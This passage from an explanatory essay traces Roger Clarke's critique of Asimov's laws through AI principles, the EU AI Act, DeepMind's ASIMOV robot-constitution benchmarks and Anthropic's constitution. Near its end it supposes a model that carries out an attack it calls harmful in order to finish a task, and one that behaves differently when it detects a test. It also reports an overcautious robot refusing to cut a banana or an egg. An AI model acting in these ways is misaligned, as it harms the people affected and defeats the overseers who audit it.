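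This new concern with explanations comes from a change in how people build software. Clarke (2026), in *How to Avoid a 'Robot Apocalypse'*, illustrates it with Robodebt, an automated Australian government scheme that pursued welfare recipients for supposed debts. A test case took years to reach a senior court, but because Robodebt used conventional code, the court could see that its logic was wrong and its operation illegal. In a shorter companion paper, *It's Time to Sit Down and Think about AI*, Clarke (2026) predicts that the next such scheme will use machine learning and will survive a legal challenge because there will be no reasoning to examine. In 1993 he had worried about how an auditor could confirm that a robot contained the right rules. In a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data, an auditor may find no readable rules.

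Clarke has been a poor forecaster of the AI industry. In the 2023 article he wrote that enthusiasm was waning and that a hard "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, was coming. Instead, people adopted generative AI faster than they had adopted personal computers or the internet, according to research he later cited. In January 2026 he was still expecting a winter. His case for keeping people in control doesn't depend on this forecast, since AI could take over more decisions if it succeeds than if it fails.

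The "Robot Apocalypse" paper, which Clarke first issued in November 2025 and revised in January 2026, mentions Asimov only briefly, as the man who claimed to have coined the word "robotics", and calls the laws an "insightful literary device". Clarke wants humans to stay in control and to treat machines as tools. He does not return to the extended set of laws or propose any other built-in laws. He still takes the broad view of what counts as robotic that he took in 1993, and includes programs that automatically send someone a fine or block their payments, and the remote controls that let a third party immobilise a car.

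### From codes of ethics to enforceable law

By 2019, companies and governments were publishing their own principles for AI. Clarke (2020), in *Principles for Responsible AI*, collected 30 such documents and merged their contents into 50 principles under ten headings. Almost all the documents contained fewer than half of the 50 principles. The European Commission's ethics guidelines were the most complete and contained 74% of them.

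Many of the principles match his 1994 advice. In the principles, he tells organisations to consult everyone affected, design AI to complement people, keep its autonomous behaviour under human control, audit their safeguards, and make it easy to find out who is responsible. He asks for a separate risk assessment from the viewpoint of each affected group, including "usees", people affected by a system they never use, such as those listed in a credit-reporting database. He also requires explanations that people can understand, and rejects the excuse that neural networks make this difficult.

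The 50 Principles share some of the weaknesses of Asimov's laws. They conflict with one another, and Clarke again uses Robbie's rough rescue of the little girl as his example. A machine may not be able to perform its intended function and also keep everyone physically safe. The principles are also vague. "Human control" can't mean that a person approves every steering correction on a bumpy road, but it should cover the choice of a military target, and somebody has to decide the cases in between. Clarke accepts these weaknesses because he is writing for professionals who can interpret the principles, and he tells them not to mistake the list for a recipe.

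Professionals can also ignore a list of principles. In the third of his 2019 articles on AI, Clarke proposed co-regulation, in which the affected groups help to write detailed rules within a law that makes those rules enforceable. By 2023 he was more critical, complaining that governments everywhere had let the AI industry use voluntary principles to avoid formal law. He wanted enforceable principles, and moratoria on dangerous techniques until they were adequately regulated. He also wanted to apply the precautionary principle, under which anyone who takes a potentially harmful action must show that it is safe.

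Clarke extended his advice to systems such as ChatGPT in *Principles for the Responsible Application of Generative AI* (2025), which deals mainly with text. He identified 20 potentially harmful attributes of generative AI. According to his later summary, they include plausible but false statements, the amplification of existing biases, and the difficulty of tracing an error to its source.

Clarke had asked for enforceable law, but in *An Evaluation of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a draft dated 10 May, Clarke (2026) concludes that the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, fails. He scored each set of rules in the Act against 16 criteria, with up to 30 points for process and 70 for content and outcomes. The rules on prohibited systems barely passed on process and failed on content and outcomes. Those for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, earned "a Very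 Bad Fail", and those for limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, did even worse. He thought the rules for general-purpose models, which underlie products like ChatGPT, were too slight to score.

Clarke has three main complaints. The first is that the Act defines an AI system so broadly that it would include a bakery valuation program from 1951. This may matter less than he suggests, since according to the Act's preamble the definition should not cover simple traditional software, and a court could read the definition that way. The second is that exceptions undermine many of the duties. For example, the operator of a system that generates text need not disclose that the text is AI-generated if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The third concerns the Act's "right to explanation", which entitles a person to learn what role the AI played and the "main elements"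 of the decision. Clarke reads this as excluding the reasoning behind the decision, which would leave the victim of a bad decision with little to challenge.

Clarke acknowledges that the scores are his subjective judgments on his own framework, and he made them as part of a critique. He also assessed the Act's text and institutions before there was much enforcement to judge. Even so, anyone can check the exceptions he lists against the Act.

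Clarke does not think amendments can fix the Act, and he again recommends co-regulation. He objects that the Act's arrangements for writing codes favour AI providers and the organisations that use their systems over the people those systems affect. He also suggests that lawmakers stop treating AI as the thing to regulate. One proposal he cites would cover any system, whatever its technology, that generates decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. This would include the automated warehouses and traffic control systems he was already calling robotic in 1994.

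## How was the analysis received, and how has its verdict been tested?

Clarke's article became an early reference point in machine ethics, the study of how people might give machines ethical principles to act on. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson reprinted it as chapter 15 of their collection *Machine Ethics* (2011). Wallach and Asaro opened the "Laying Foundations" section of their collection *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics* (2016) with its two parts. That section is in date order, so the article's position partly reflects how early Clarke wrote it.

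In a list dated 30 December 2025, Clarke counted over 400 Google citations for the whole article. His five papers on drones, published about twenty years later, have over 900 in total. In April 2026, the ANU's record for the second part of the article showed 78 citations in Scopus, a more selective database. Some authors cite the article only in passing, including two of the pairs discussed below.

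Clarke had claimed, without much evidence, that Asimov's Laws were influencing real technology, but some evidence later came from governments. Hedlund and Persson (2024), in *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?*, report that South Korea drew up a Robot Ethics Charter in 2007 that an official said would reflect the laws. In 2016, a draft report in the European Parliament proposed the laws as guiding principles. But the revised Korean charter of 2018 does not mention Asimov, and the European proposal disappeared after heavy criticism.

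### Other responses to the Three Laws

Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to turn the First Law into something a program could follow. Their paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, does not cite Clarke, but they shared his concern about machines that do damage while obeying orders. One of their examples is a program that frees up disk space by deleting irreplaceable files.

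They replaced the word "harm" with a list of conditions that the program must not upset. A plan satisfies the constraint *dont-disturb(C)* if everything that met condition C when the program received its order still meets it after each action. The weaker constraint *restore(C)* requires this only after the final action, so the program may upset C temporarily. *Dont-disturb* outranks human orders, as the First Law does, but *restore* does not apply where the order itself requires C to be false.

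Suppose someone orders a program to free storage space, and a *dont-disturb* constraint protects every file that has no backup on tape. Before adding an action to its plan, the program checks whether the action would break a constraint. Deleting a paper with no backup would break this one, so the program can copy the paper to tape first or look for another way to free the space. If it finds no safe way, it should refuse the order.

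Any set of *dont-disturb* constraints is consistent, because each one forbids only new violations and a program that does nothing creates none. A program therefore can't deadlock over two people in equal danger. But this works only because the constraints leave out half of the First Law, the duty to prevent harm. Weld and Etzioni considered adding this duty, but feared that a program might neglect useful work to keep watching for danger, and that users would find its interventions "extremely annoying".

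Their result counts against a sweeping reading of Clarke's verdict, since it describes rules that a machine can follow reliably. But somebody still has to decide what goes on the list, and the result assumes that the program has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable effect. Those are close to the conditions of a structured decision, which Clarke was willing to automate.

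The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson objects to the laws on moral grounds. In *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011), the chapter that follows Clarke's in *Machine Ethics*, she argues that Asimov himself rejected them in "The Bicentennial Man". Andrew, the robot in that story, is an artist who asks for his freedom, and two strangers nearly make him dismantle himself for their amusement. She argues that a robot like Andrew should not have to be a slave, and that such machines could be more ethical than most people.

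Her earlier article, *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007), does not cite Clarke. In it, she finds the laws unsatisfactory whatever the moral status of robots. Even if robots have no rights, she argues, people's duties to other humans give them a reason to treat robots respectfully. She recommends starting with a program that advises people on ethical dilemmas, which avoids the need to settle the machine's moral status.

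Clarke's practical objection would disappear if the laws worked perfectly, but Anderson's would remain. In the Second Law, Clarke sees the risk that a burglar could tell a robot guard to wait, while Anderson worries about what people could do to the robot. Even so, her advisory program fits his recommendation that machines should help with difficult decisions but people should make them.

Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, proposed three laws to replace Asimov's in a 2009 article. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles, so the robot might ignore a hacker or ask a stranger to have a superior confirm an order. The third lets a robot protect itself,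 as long as it can hand over control smoothly. *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics* also includes their article.

Murphy and Woods cite Clarke as one of the few who had discussed whether robots could perceive and reason well enough to follow Asimov's Laws. Clarke asked how a robot should define a human, but they raised the more basic practical objection that robots could not reliably recognise one. *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a post from the rescue robotics centre CRASAR, gives the example of a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people, when it was only avoiding sources of heat.

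Hedlund and Persson keep most of Asimov's wording but address all four laws to AI developers, who, under the First Law, "have a responsibility to see to it" that an algorithm does not injure a human being. They apply these laws to the developer of a recommender algorithm, which selects what people see online. They assume that showing people very different content damages democracy, and that damaging democracy harms humanity. Under these assumptions, the Zeroth Law forbids the developer to give different people different results for the same search, even if they would prefer personalized ones.

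Based on this exercise, they amend the laws so that the algorithm should obey only authorised people and protect itself only in the form its developer intended. They think the amended laws are promising for present-day AI, at least in this case, but would not be enough for a conscious superintelligence whose development nobody could foresee.

Hedlund and Persson present Clarke as offering the laws as guidelines, and cite him as saying that the laws should benefit everyone equally and that "harm" is vague. Their example shows how much that vagueness matters even when a human interprets the laws. A developer who believed that personal search results did more good than harm could obey the same Zeroth Law and build the opposite product. Clarke wanted consultation, audit and legal liability to deal with such disagreements, while Hedlund and Persson's analysis depends mostly on the developer's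 own judgment.

### Giving a robot a constitution

For a long time nobody could test the laws on a real machine, because no machine understood them. When roboticists were asked in 2009 why they could not build the laws into robots, they answered, "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and point out that AI models can now read English. Their team at Google DeepMind tested robot constitutions, which are lists of rules in ordinary language that go into the prompt of a model that controls a robot. The model can ignore these rules, whereas Asimov's robots could not disobey their laws.

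The team built a set of test questions called the ASIMOV benchmark. They started with images of ordinary homes and offices and used AI models to add hazards, such as a small child next to the robot. They also used AI models to write safe and unsafe instructions for each scene. Other questions came from hospital injury reports and from moral dilemmas, some based on science fiction. People labelled a sample of the instructions as desirable or undesirable, and a tested model's score is the percentage of those labels it matched.

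The team asked each model with a constitution whether an instruction violated it. In a second, "adversary" mode, they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow its constitution. This was meant to separate the effect of the rules from what the model had already learned. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Rules in the prompt | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|
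| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 generated rules, about 17,000 characters | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment, about 298,000 characters | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The small gain from Asimov's Laws in normal mode is weak evidence against Clarke, because the test without a constitution used a more ambiguous question, whether the instruction was undesirable, which put the model at a disadvantage. The single rule "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, higher than the Three Laws. Those three words don't explain what harm is, so most of the meaning must have come from the model, and the rule itself contributed little to the score. Ambiguity therefore seems to do less damage than Clarke expected when a machine already has a fair grasp of what people consider harmful.

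Clarke also expected longer sets of laws to make the old problems worse, and the evidence for this is mixed. In each round of amendment, a model searched for a situation in which a rule failed and rewrote the rule to handle it. Asimov's Laws got worse after ten rounds, but many generated constitutions improved. The one with the highest average across both modes was also one of the longest. At nearly 300,000 characters, it is about as long as a short novel, so it has lost the appeal of the short originals.

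Even with that constitution, the model disagreed with people on about one instruction in eight in normal mode. This supports Clarke's verdict on reliability, although some of the disagreements may be about preferences rather than injuries. In a live trial, a model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues do not call the objection to cutting the egg a failure, because people disagree about using animals for food. They conclude that no perfect constitution exists and that a constitution can't work without common sense to interpret it. This is close to Clarke's view of rules on their own, though they do not cite him.

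The constitutions partly address Clarke's worry about values scattered across a system. Text in a prompt is easy to replace, and a hospital can use different rules from a factory. But the model's understanding of words like "harm" is still spread across its numerical weights, and editing the text does not change it.

The same team also used a second model to check commands from a model that an attacker had already compromised. In seven dangerous driving situations, the checker caught five of the bad commands using Asimov's four laws, and all seven after the laws had gone through five rounds of amendment. Seven cases are very few, and the experiment tests supervision more than built-in laws. Such supervision is closer to the layers of control that Clarke recommended in 1994.

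A companion study, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), drew its questions from 824 works of science fiction and related books. Generated constitutions raised agreement with human values from 79.4% to 95.8%. The machines' decisions in the original works scored only 21.2%, which fits the suspicion that writers choose cases where something goes wrong. In both studies, a model judges a decision described to it, so they test whether it can interpret a rule but not whether it would follow that rule while doing a job.

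### Applying a rule to what the robot sees

The second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, comes a little closer to testing action. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models precise limits instead of broad principles. In one example, the robot can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and the model has to point to the objects in a picture that the robot may lift.

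The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did well with written scenarios, picking the most likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging the effect of an action, where the top score was 74%. When models had to apply a stated limit to a picture, they broke it in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

In one test, the rule forbade touching anything hot from friction, and the picture showed a smoking rope. The model's written reasoning identified the hot part of the rope as the part to avoid, but its answer pointed to that same part. The rule was clear enough, but the model had apparently misread the request as asking for the forbidden objects. The case supports Clarke's argument that laws can control a robot only as part of a system with adequate senses and reasoning.

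Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 more examples, with a penalty for pointing at a forbidden object. The model then broke the limits less often than any of the major models they compared it with, so such failures may not be inherent in rules.

Google DeepMind combines constitutions with other safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a robot model that considers safety before it acts and can trigger lower-level systems, such as collision avoidance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that covers how a model coordinates safety measures and resolves uncertainty. Using several safeguards is a design choice, not a test result, but it agrees with Clarke, because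 a company that trusted rules to constrain a robot reliably would have less need for other protections.

### Models that learn their rules in training

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution. In the version published in January 2026, the company generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, but argues that they often fail to cover unforeseen situations. It keeps a short list of "hard constraints", such as never helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties, which no instruction or argument may override.

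The hard constraints forbid Claude from doing certain things but do not require it to prevent others from doing them. Claude can therefore satisfy all of them at once by refusing, just as doing nothing satisfies Weld and Etzioni's constraints. Like Weld and Etzioni, Anthropic left out the First Law's clause about inaction, which avoids one kind of deadlock.

Anthropic's constitution is a statement of intent, so it can't confirm or refute Clarke's verdict. Anthropic shares his doubt that rules can cover every case. But Clarke wanted people to keep the decisions that need judgment, while Anthropic tries to train judgment into the model and asks it not to undermine human oversight.

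A model may not act on the judgment it learned in training. For example, it might call an attack on a software project harmful when asked, but carry out that attack when doing so would help it finish a task.

Such a case would support Clarke's verdict, but the failure would differ from most of those he took from Asimov. A robot in the stories may misunderstand harm or weigh it badly, but it can't knowingly break the First Law. Training doesn't make it impossible for a model to knowingly break a rule it has learned.

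An auditor who only questioned the model would miss this fault. Watching the model at work would be a better check, but a model might behave differently if it detected signs of a test, which would make the audit that Clarke worried about even harder.
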